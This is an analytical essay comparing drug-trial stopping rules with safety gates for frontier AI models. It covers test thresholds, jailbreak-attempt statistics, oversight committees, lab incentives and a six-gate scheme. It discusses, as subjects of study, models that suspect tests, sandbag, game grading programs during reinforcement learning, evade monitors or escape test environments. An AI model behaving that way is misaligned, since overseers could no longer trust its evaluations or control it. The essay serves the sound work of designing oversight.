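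The threshold can still be too strict or too lenient. In *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*, a project team first planned to continue only if at least eight of 40 patients responded. A simulation of the drug's expected value suggested that this was probably too strict. It is best to check this before the trial, when nobody can change the threshold to make a known result pass or fail.

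The same rule works in reverse for a harm, where a lower result is better. The lab sets a maximum failure rate it could tolerate and a lower target rate. It continues if it can be confident that the true rate is below the maximum. It sends the model back for rework if it can be confident that the true rate is above the target.

For example, a lab might make 500 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model, with a target failure rate of 0.5% and a maximum of 2%. If it wants 95% confidence for a "go" or "rework" decision, up to four failures mean "go", five mean "consider", and six or more mean "rework".

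| What the gate tests | True rate | Go | Consider | Stop or rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, 20 patients | 25% respond (target) | 77% | 13% | 9% |
| Drug, 20 patients | 10% respond (minimum) | 13% | 19% | 68% |
| Model, 500 attempts | 0.5% fail (target) | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| Model, 500 attempts | 2% fail (maximum) | 3% | 4% | 93% |

The confidence levels depend on which mistake is worse. AstraZeneca typically accepts a 20% risk of a false go but only a 10% risk of a false stop. That suits an early drug trial, but a safety gate that leads straight to users needs a lower risk of a false go than of a false stop. It also needs a default for unclear results. Anthropic and OpenAI in effect treated "consider" as "not yet" when they added safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a danger.

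Repeated testing weakens any of these rules. In the example above, a model at the maximum failure rate has only a 3% chance of passing. If the lab tests it up to ten times, with trivial changes between tests, the chance that it passes at least once is about 25%. Drug statisticians face a similar problem whenever they look at trial data early. In one of Frewer's trial designs, an early look would halt 69% of useless drugs halfway through, but it would also raise the chance of wrongly stopping a drug that meets its target from 10% to 15%. Frewer's team could calculate that increase in advance because the trial plan fixed the number of looks. An AI lab that retrains a model until it passes should likewise count its attempts, and reserve some tests that it never uses during retraining.

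### How many clean results are enough

When testers try to make a model do something dangerous and never succeed, the strength of that evidence depends on how many times they tried. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* attempts without a failure, the lab can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

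Thirty attempts without a failure therefore rule out only a failure rate above 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 takes 300 such attempts, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000. If one attempt fails, the lab would need about 4,700 attempts in total to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Max Schons applies this rule to groups that might misuse a model. He assumes that about 1,000 groups worldwide could each spend around $1 million trying. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such groups would succeed, a lab would need about 3,000 test teams with the same budget, at a total cost of $3 billion. Schons notes that vaccine trials need about 3,000 participants for the same statistical reason but cost perhaps a hundredth as much.

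The calculation depends on several guesses. The number of groups is an assumption, as Schons says, and not all of them would want to misuse a model. The hired teams would also have to be as skilled and determined as real attackers. Even then, a small chance of success for each group could add up to a large total risk. If 1,000 groups each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. A lab should therefore start from the total risk it can accept and work back to the success rate per group that it has to rule out.

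Amateurs are easier to imitate. Schons points to Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a model into breaking its rules, which has drawn more than a million sessions. But if players copy each other's tricks, those sessions amount to fewer than a million independent attempts. Similarly, if a lab generates 3,000 automated test prompts by making 100 small variations on each of 30 ideas, it may learn little more than it would from 30 attempts, and the upper limit it can put on the failure rate could be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

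### What a null result can exclude

The attempts above test whether a model will give dangerous help, but a randomised trial is the best way to find out whether that help makes any difference to the person receiving it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices, who averaged less than 5 on a 30-point scale of experience. They worked in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only ordinary internet resources.

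The AI models made no significant difference. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (about 7%).

Because so few participants succeeded, the effect of the AI models is uncertain. By a standard calculation, they could have done anything from lowering the completion rate by 10 percentage points to raising it by 7. The result is hard to reconcile with a model that lets a third of novices finish the work, but it is compatible with one that doubles their chances. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 69% succeeded against 55%, though that gap could be due to chance.

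Under a three-outcome rule, the decision would depend on the limit the lab had set beforehand. If the lab could tolerate anything short of a fivefold increase, this trial would support a go. If it wanted to rule out a doubling, the result would be "consider", and the trial would have needed roughly 350 people or more to rule that out.

In Anthropic's own trial of Claude Opus 4, by contrast, the model greatly improved people's written plans for acquiring a weapon. The two trials used different people and different models, so they don't contradict each other. But the choice of test matters, because laboratory work is much closer to the danger itself than a written plan, and nobody yet knows how well plans predict laboratory results. Plans can be measured early and conveniently, but a developer that relies on them may add safeguards it doesn't need. If it waits for laboratory results, it will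 get them late. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

The trial also included only novices, so it does not rule out that the same models would help a trained biologist, who is less likely to be held back by clumsy technique and more likely to benefit from advice on a specific problem.

### When the model suspects a test

A model can behave differently in a test only if it suspects that it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

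A model may note that it could be in a test without behaving differently as a result. The institute has looked for deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. By the end of 2025, it had found that some models can sandbag when a prompt tells them to, but it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

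Suspicion still weakens the evidence, because a model that passes may be safe or may behave safely only when it suspects a test. Suppose the test used on the 100 projects at the gate would normally catch 80% of unsafe models, but a third of unsafe models recognise it and behave well. The catch rate falls to 53%, and the unsafe share of the models that pass rises from 5% to more than 11%. Running the test more often would not help, because even after three thousand clean attempts, the 3/*n* limit applies only to how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

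One remedy is to compare the scenarios in which the model voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't. If it voiced suspicion in 96% of 300 scenarios, only about 12 would remain, and 12 clean results cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 20%. The model might also suspect a test without writing it down. Labs can make scenarios more realistic, or build them from records of real use. They can also monitor what the model does in ordinary internal work, where its guesses about being tested are more often wrong. That gives better evidence, but the lab collects it only after letting the model through an earlier gate.

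### Choosing what to measure

Labs that want shared limits also have to agree on what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure called perplexity and published OpenAI's own scores. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made it the preferred measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

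A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

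Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from this kind of prediction, and that later training mainly harnesses it. There is some evidence for this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that falling loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many other benchmarks became obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss reflects only pretraining and misses any gains from RL. The figures below compare four OpenAI models on a composite score of general capability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica report them from the exchange.

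| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's curve, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those models came out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress.

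Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily game the measure, for example by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. The average loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300, but one divides it into 150 tokens and the other into 120. Their average losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7 and 12. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but Mowshowitz notes that differences in data and training methods also make scores hard to compare between labs.

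The third objection is that a limit only on pretraining will lead labs to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Drug developers face this difficulty with surrogate endpoints, which they measure in place of the outcome patients care about because the surrogates change sooner. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* (Seo and Woo, 2026) reviews several that misled companies. The liver drug cenicriviroc appeared to reduce scarring in Phase II, but the company ended the Phase III trial because the drug did not work. The asthma drug fevipiprant lowered the number of inflammatory cells in patients' sputum, but failed to reduce asthma attacks as intended in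 Phase III. Seo and Woo say nobody can tell whether the cell count was the wrong thing to measure or the drug's benefit was too small.

Fevipiprant improved the surrogate but not the outcome, whereas with o3 the outcome changed and the surrogate did not. The second error is more dangerous for a limit that is supposed to give warning. Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of the danger the limit is meant to control. It is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, and danger also depends on a model's goals, its safeguards and who has access to it.

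Perplexity is still useful because it costs little to measure and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, before the lab spends anything on RL. Pachocki himself suggested combining it with other measurements, and Altman and Brockman would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. Kaplan, whose company competes with OpenAI and would be bound by the same limits, proposes also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

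Labs that use several measures should be careful about adding them up. Seo and Woo score drug programmes out of 100 on five criteria, but some failures end a programme whatever its total. Avacopan, a treatment for inflamed blood vessels, scores 72.5 and still fails, because European regulators concluded that they could no longer trust the trial evidence behind it. Seo and Woo scored these drugs in hindsight, so their scorecard has not yet been shown to predict outcomes. The rule that some failures override the total is still sound, and a model that can evade monitoring should not pass a gate because its other scores raise the average.

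## Who decides to stop, and what they are rewarded for

Even with a good test and a threshold fixed in advance, someone has to act on a failing result, and that person may lose a bonus, a job or several years' work if the project ends. Gary Cupit, a licensing executive at Novartis, once told an audience that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) puts the cost of a drug in trials at about $30,000 a day, so the extra year wastes about $11 million on each drug that fails.

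### Why failing projects continue

In 2015 Richard Peck and four colleagues examined in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* why companies sometimes apply to begin human trials despite unpromising data, according to The Medicine Maker. Four of the five later worked with McMeekin and colleagues, who blame "progression bias", a reluctance to end failing projects quickly. Citing the 2015 article, McMeekin and colleagues call large drug companies notoriously bad at ending such projects. They expect start-ups to be worse, because a start-up may have only one drug, and owners who hope to sell the company have a reason to play down its risks. The large companies had hoped that start-ups would be better at stopping.

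Guedj and Scharfstein had already tested part of this argument in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004). They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. They classed companies with annual revenue of $30 million or less as small, and divided these by whether they held more or less than $30 million in cash.

| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
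|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Small, less cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Small, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

The small companies sent more of their drugs into Phase II, where those drugs did worse than the established companies' drugs. Tumours shrank in an average of 6% of the small companies' patients, compared with 12% at established companies. Of the drugs that reached Phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 29% of those from established companies and 8.5% of those from small ones.

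The small companies with more cash had the worst record, so a shortage of money cannot explain these results. A company with plenty of cash can start the next trial without having to persuade investors, who may refuse to pay for it if the drug looks weak.

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a rule. A company should run a Phase II trial if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success, minus the cost of the trial, is at least what it could get by dropping the drug. If success is worth $100 million, the trial costs $20 million and a dropped drug is worth nothing, the company should go ahead only if the chance of success is at least 20%. But managers may also want to keep their jobs and preserve the value of their specialised knowledge. If that is worth $10 million to them, they will go ahead even when the chance of success is only 10%. The same calculation also describes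 managers who are sincerely too hopeful, so the study cannot separate self-interest from optimism.

Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for another possible explanation, that small companies were gambling on more valuable drugs. The small companies' drugs were no more novel on average, and the seven that reached the market had average first-year sales of $12.7 million, against $99.7 million for the established companies' drugs. Established companies may still have started with better drugs or run better trials. The study also cannot show how many of the drugs they held back would have worked.

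A frontier AI lab resembles the small company with plenty of cash, because it has a great deal of investors' money and its standing depends heavily on its next model. But the lab is better placed, because it can keep selling its older models while it repairs the new one.

Contracts can make stopping harder even at a large company. In *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, Guedj studied 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies, including 447 developed under contract with the smaller firms that had discovered them. The large companies continued the contracted projects more often, yet those projects were less likely to succeed. Guedj suspects that the contracts left less room to change course. According to *A breath of fresh air* (2009), other studies disagree about whether licensed drugs do worse.

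An AI lab can avoid this problem by waiting until a model has passed its gate before promising a partner a release date. As a related safeguard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's safety policy.

### What drug companies rewarded

At Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, research head Robert Ruffolo set annual numerical targets for compounds entering development, compounds entering human trials and applications for approval. Ruffolo said that Wyeth had met them every year since 2001 and that scientists hated the approach, according to *Productivity counts*. Wyeth also began to link scientists' pay to research goals, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Wyeth Aims For Two NME Launches A Year Under Retooled R&D Program*.

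According to IN VIVO Blog (2008), Ruffolo believed that science was not improving the odds of success, so a company had to start with a certain number of compounds to get a certain number out at the end. The scheme has the same weakness as AstraZeneca's old volume goals, because a team that is two compounds short in December can meet its quota by lowering its standards. Wyeth met its targets, but it is unclear whether the scheme worked, because these accounts give no success rates from before and after the change in pay.

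By 2018 AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline were trying to weaken the reward for moving drugs forward. "If you reward progression, you will get progression," GlaxoSmithKline's research head, Hal Barron, told a conference, according to Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge*. GlaxoSmithKline had cut or handed over 65 programmes in about a year and a half. AstraZeneca's success rate had risen by then, but nobody had measured how much the new incentives contributed. AstraZeneca's Mene Pangalos called the improvement "a blip" and wanted to see it last another five or ten years.

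Paying only for eventual success does not solve the problem either. Suppose a team will share $100,000 if its drug reaches the market and get nothing otherwise. At a 5% chance of success, continuing is worth $5,000 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the team has a reason to continue. If the company wants to end projects with less than a 20% chance, it could pay $20,000 for a well-founded stop. A team with a 10% chance would then expect to earn more by stopping, but a team with a 30% chance would not. Independent reviewers would have to agree that the project had been worth starting, or teams could earn money by proposing hopeless projects and then stopping them.

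### The committee that sees the results first

Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent experts from outside the company who examine the results while the trial is running and watch for reasons to stop it. It usually includes doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. The company pays the members for their time, but they should have no stake in the drug's success. Companies use these committees mainly in large trials and in trials where patients could die or suffer serious harm.

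In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the company's project team do not know who is receiving the drug. A separate statistician gives the committee the results for each group. Company staff may join an open session to discuss topics such as recruitment and missing data, but they leave before the committee compares the groups. The project team therefore cannot act on an encouraging early trend by changing the trial or in any other way.

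Before the committee sees any results, a written charter sets out how it will work. The committee might meet every six months, or after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the expected deaths. The trial's plan states what evidence would justify stopping because the drug is harmful, the drug clearly works, or the trial no longer has a realistic chance of success.

Because the committee looks at the data repeatedly, it should require strong evidence before declaring early success. If a committee checks a useless drug five times and accepts a 5% risk of error each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. One common rule stops a trial early for benefit only if chance alone would produce such a strong result less than once in 1,000 trials. Committees generally need less evidence to stop for harm, because they should not leave patients on a dangerous drug until the danger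 is certain.

The committee makes a recommendation and the company formally decides. But a company that ignored a warning of serious harm would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees, so it has good reason to comply.

AI labs could copy much of this arrangement. A committee of outside experts could see test results and incident logs at fixed points in training and internal deployment, before the project's leaders had decided how to interpret them. The committee would have to work much faster, because a training run may last only weeks. Blinding would rarely be practical, since engineers have to watch a run closely to operate it safely.

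### Who can stop a model

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given outsiders this role in its published policy. The table compares their general rules with those of a drug trial that has a monitoring committee. It leaves out OpenAI's September proposal for vetoes over training runs.

| | Drug trial | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Independent committee | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report |
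| Who decides | The company | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can intervene | The regulator can halt the trial | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| Outside review | Built in | Optional | Required in some cases, or when the Trust asks |

At both labs, the chief executive takes part in the final decision and is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The decision is therefore less separate from commercial interests than it was at Lilly's Chorus unit, whose staff had little to gain from a favourable result.

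OpenAI has some checks on its leaders besides the board. Under the Preparedness Framework, employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out if leadership had rejected the group's advice. But leadership controls the resources for carrying out the framework and appoints the group's chair, who settles any decision the group needs to make.

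OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It requires OpenAI to record why it accepts a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. If the conditions are specific enough, they can serve as stopping rules. For example, OpenAI might approve a model because its monitors catch 95% of planted attacks, and commit to reviewing the approval if that figure drops below 90%. The framework lets OpenAI decide whether to consult outside experts.

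At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has more say over outside scrutiny than over the decision itself. It can require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. These terms are stronger than those METR had in August, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

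The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. External reviewers may receive it up to a week after that and have 30 days to comment, so their review can influence what happens next but may come too late to affect the original decision. Anthropic plans to work towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would make the reviews more useful as part of a gate.

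About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not cover whether the company's decisions were right. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly summary of these reports.

Both labs will soon have another outside check. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary White House accord that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly which standards to apply.

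The auditors could confirm that a lab ran the tests it described, set its thresholds before seeing the results and reported the failures as well as the successes. Readers of a public safety report cannot check any of this. But the reported commitments do not give auditors the power to block a release, and an auditor that depends on a lab for future work may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic's rule that the Trust must approve external reviewers would be a sensible model for choosing auditors too.

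### Incentives that an AI lab could change

Four lessons from the drug industry could apply to AI labs. The table shows how far OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted them in their published policies.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pay does not depend on launch dates | No rule on pay, but under the September guidelines managers answer for a run's safety case in performance reviews | No rule |
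| Staff get credit for well-founded stops | No rule | No rule |
| People outside the project team decide | Partly, through the advisory group and the proposed vetoes | Partly, through the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Time and computing power reserved for testing | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

Removing launch dates from bonuses is the simplest of these changes. A team that will lose money if a model ships in July instead of June has a reason to treat an unclear test result as a pass. A lab could instead hold back part of the bonus until the model had been in use for six months, and reduce it if a serious problem appeared that the team should have caught. Other staff would need to look for such problems, because the team would have a reason to hide them. Employees who own shares would still gain from a fast launch, so changing bonuses would only partly remove the incentive to rush.

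Credit for stopping a project should depend on how good the team's evidence was when it made the decision. A quota for stopped projects would repeat Wyeth's mistake in reverse, because teams would stop projects just to meet it. Reviewers who do not know the outcome can judge the decision fairly by checking whether the team asked the decisive question early and reported the answer plainly. Teams should get the same credit for sending a model back for rework as for stopping it.

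Guedj and Scharfstein argue that senior managers at an established drug company can stop one drug because they have others to choose from. A manager from another department of an AI lab does not have the same independence from a project if everyone's bonus depends on the same model. A lab would come closer to that independence with a reviewer whose pay and next job do not depend on the release, and whose decision to stop the project stands unless the chief executive overrules it in writing.

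Labs also need to protect testing time from schedule pressure. In 2024 Anthropic found that its rule of testing every three months had led staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. One round overran by three days, and the extra time improved it. A lab could reserve three weeks and 5% of a project's computing budget for its main safety tests, and postpone the launch if training overran. Otherwise, because testing comes last, any earlier delay will tend to leave less time for it.

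### When competitors do not wait

A drug patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. A company that adds a year to a trial loses a year of protected sales, but nobody else can sell the same molecule in the meantime. Drug companies still race rivals with similar medicines, and Bloomberg describes the pressure to reach the market first. AI labs have much less protection. A competitor can build a model that does the same work without copying anything, and a lab that waits six months may release a model that is already out of date.

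Suppose two labs share a market worth $10 billion, and each must choose whether to spend several months on extra safety tests. If only one skips the tests, it takes $2 billion in sales from the other. Each untested release also risks an accident that would damage the whole industry, at an expected cost of $1 billion to each lab. The table shows what each lab would earn, in billions of dollars.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips the tests |
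|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 6 |
| **Lab A skips the tests** | A earns 6, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Each lab earns $1 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever the other lab does. Both therefore skip them and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had tested. The result is even worse for the public, whose losses are not in the table.

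This is the case for shared rules, and Anthropic uses a version of it to explain why it dropped its commitment to pause. It argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Any shared rule would need inspections, because in the example a lab earns the most by skipping the tests while its rival obeys.

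A single lab's gates can still make sense under the same assumptions if they are quick. Suppose the tests take one week and skipping them gains only $0.5 billion in sales. If its rival tests, a lab that skips them earns $4.5 billion instead of $5 billion, and skipping also leaves it worse off if its rival skips. In this example, a lab should test on its own whenever the sales it would lose are smaller than the damage it would expect to suffer from its own untested release. If lawsuits and angry customers raised the expected cost to the lab responsible from $1 billion to $2.5 billion, even the tests that take several months would be worth running alone.

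Some dangers also fall first on the lab that creates them. A model that tampers with safety research or escapes from a test environment harms its developer whether or not competitors are careful. The lab therefore has good reason to isolate training runs, monitor its models and check them before wide internal use, and none of these steps requires an agreement with anyone.

Labs can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and would cost about the same to adopt. It has not promised to delay a model while it does so. Such imitation can spread a better filter or monitoring system through the industry, but it is unlikely to spread a pause of several months, because pausing would set the second lab back as much as the first.

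## A set of gates for an AI lab, stage by stage

A lab's gates should start before release, because many of the precautions it has good reason to take on its own come before then. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's life into planning, training and the period after deployment, and puts most of the risk work into planning. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and deciding well before release reduces the pressure from a launch date. During training, the lab mainly has to measure the model's abilities and search for unforeseen dangers.

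The criteria pair each sign of danger with a required level of protection. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the lab cannot reach that level, it pauses development.

The scheme below uses the same idea but has six gates, because a model can do more harm each time it gains access to something new, such as software tools, the lab's own code or the public.

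### The document that a team brings to a gate

At each gate, the team presents a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts. The scope covers the model, its users and the safeguards around it. The objective is the level of safety the model must reach. The arguments explain why the model reaches that level, and the evidence supports each argument. Reviewers assume the model is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. Test results alone are not a safety case, because reviewers would have to work out for themselves why the results should reassure them.

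In one illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. No lab could test that directly, because by the 3/*n* rule it would need 30 million years of use without such an event. The lab instead argues that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and uses tests to support this narrower claim. Once a model has those abilities, the lab must show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities for harm, and researchers do not yet know how to show either reliably.

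*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as aviation but left out much of the method. Aircraft engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until the aircraft retires. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and conclude that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the argument. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

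Feakins and colleagues also criticise writing a separate safety case for each stage, because a choice in pretraining can create a danger that appears only when the model is in use. A lab with six gates could easily make this mistake, so it should keep one safety case per model, open it at the first gate and extend it at each later one. Two tools that Feakins and colleagues recommend would help. A hazard log is a running list of dangers and what the lab has done about each. A risk owner is a named person who decides whether to accept the danger that remains. If a small run shows that a training method encourages cheating, the people who test the finished model months later can find that result in the log.

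The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate why a wing will hold, but AI researchers can rarely trace a model's good behaviour to a particular training decision. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests than one for an aircraft does. Buhl and colleagues also mention that some industries start the safety case before they build the system, so part of the dispute is about emphasis. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

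### The six gates

In the tables, C marks current practice in at least one lab, P marks a published proposal, and I marks an inference from the experience of drug companies and AI labs.

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Criterion set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the lab commits compute | Can the lab protect the model it expects to build? (P) | Forecasts of dangerous abilities (P) and a costed plan for safeguards (I) | Every safeguard the forecast calls for has a budget and a completion date (I) |
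| 2. After small-scale runs | Does a new training method or task environment encourage cheating or deception? (P) | Small models trained with it and without it (I) | A maximum rate of cheating, however much the method improves ability (I) |
| 3. Before large-scale RL | Would isolation and monitoring hold if the model misbehaved? (P) | Attacks on the research environment (C) and planted misbehaviour for the monitors to catch (I) | No known route to the internet, and a minimum catch rate (I) |
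| 4. Before internal deployment | Will the model stay within its instructions when it can reach real code and data? (C) | Alignment tests (C) and incident logs from RL (I) | A maximum rate of serious unauthorised actions, counting only tests the model does not seem to suspect (I) |
| 5. Before limited release | Can vetted users benefit without exposing the model to attackers? (C) | Tests of dangerous abilities, attacks on the safeguards (C) and incidents from internal use (C) | Safeguards strong enough for the abilities found (P) |
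| 6. Before general release | Will the safeguards hold against anyone who tries to break them? (C) | Attacks by outside testers (C) and incidents from limited release (I) | A maximum success rate for attackers (I) |

The second table covers the decision itself. The limits, rework and stops in it are inferences unless marked otherwise.

| Gate | Who decides | If evidence is missing | Go with limits | Rework | Stop |
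|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads of research and safety (I) | The lab commits no compute (I) | Train a smaller model | Plan stronger safeguards | Build nothing of this size for now (P) |
| 2 | A research manager and a reviewer from another team (I) | The method stays in small, isolated runs (I) | Use it for a narrow set of tasks | Repair the environment or its grader (P) | Drop the method |
| 3 | Heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto (P) | The run does not start (P) | Run without tools | Fix the isolation or the monitors (C) | Store the pretrained model |
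| 4 | The same three people (I) | The model stays isolated (I) | Give access to a few staff (C) | Retrain the model or add monitoring (C) | Keep the model for isolated research |
| 5 | The chief executive (C), after an outside committee gives written advice (I) | Use stays internal (I) | Admit fewer partners | Strengthen the filters | Cancel outside release |
| 6 | As at gate 5 | Release stays limited (I) | Let a weaker model answer risky requests (C) | Strengthen the filters | Keep the release limited (C) |

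A P in the table can describe a rule that a lab has started to apply, such as those in OpenAI's September guidelines.

Stopping at Gate 1 costs the least because the lab has spent almost nothing. The gate's weakness is that its evidence consists of forecasts. Campos and colleagues would base these forecasts on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as compute grows, and check them against measurements during training. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is already a step towards such a gate. According to METR, companies that sign it agree to proceed with development only if they judge the severe risks acceptable.

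Gate 4 has some legal backing in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments before extensive internal use. The law leaves the criteria to the developer.

A gate's outcome should depend on which safeguard is missing. Under its policy, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, restricts release if its protection against misuse is too weak. It pauses further development if its protection against theft is too weak, because a thief can take a model that the company never released.

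Campos and colleagues would also separate the managers responsible for a risk from the executive who challenges their decisions. At gates 3 and 4, the head of safety should therefore not be responsible for delivering a launch.

### What to stop early, and how to release less

A drug company with dozens of candidates can usefully measure its attrition. A lab that trains two large models a year and stops one has an attrition of 50%, but two models are too few for that figure to be informative. The lab has far more training methods, task environments and small runs, and it should expect to stop these often. They cost little, and an isolated small model can do little harm. If gate 2 never stops anything, it is probably too easy, as AstraZeneca's Phase I was.

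Task environments deserve particular attention because a flawed one can teach a model a bad habit. If a model can earn full marks on a coding task by altering the grading program, RL will reward it for doing so. OpenAI's guidelines call for AI agents to find and repair such environments, according to 卜. They also call for researchers to track "meta-gaming", in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response.

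"Quality over volume" can mean fewer general releases, with more testing of each. A safety team with 48 working weeks a year can spend six weeks on each of eight releases, or 12 on each of four. But fewer releases also mean larger jumps between models, and use by a small group reveals problems that tests miss. A lab can get some of the benefits of both approaches by releasing small changes often to a restricted group and only occasionally to the public.

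It can also mean refusing to count near-identical safeguards as extra protection. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One had four safety mechanisms. Ee and colleagues recount that the fall disengaged one and the bomber's break-up disabled two more, so a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

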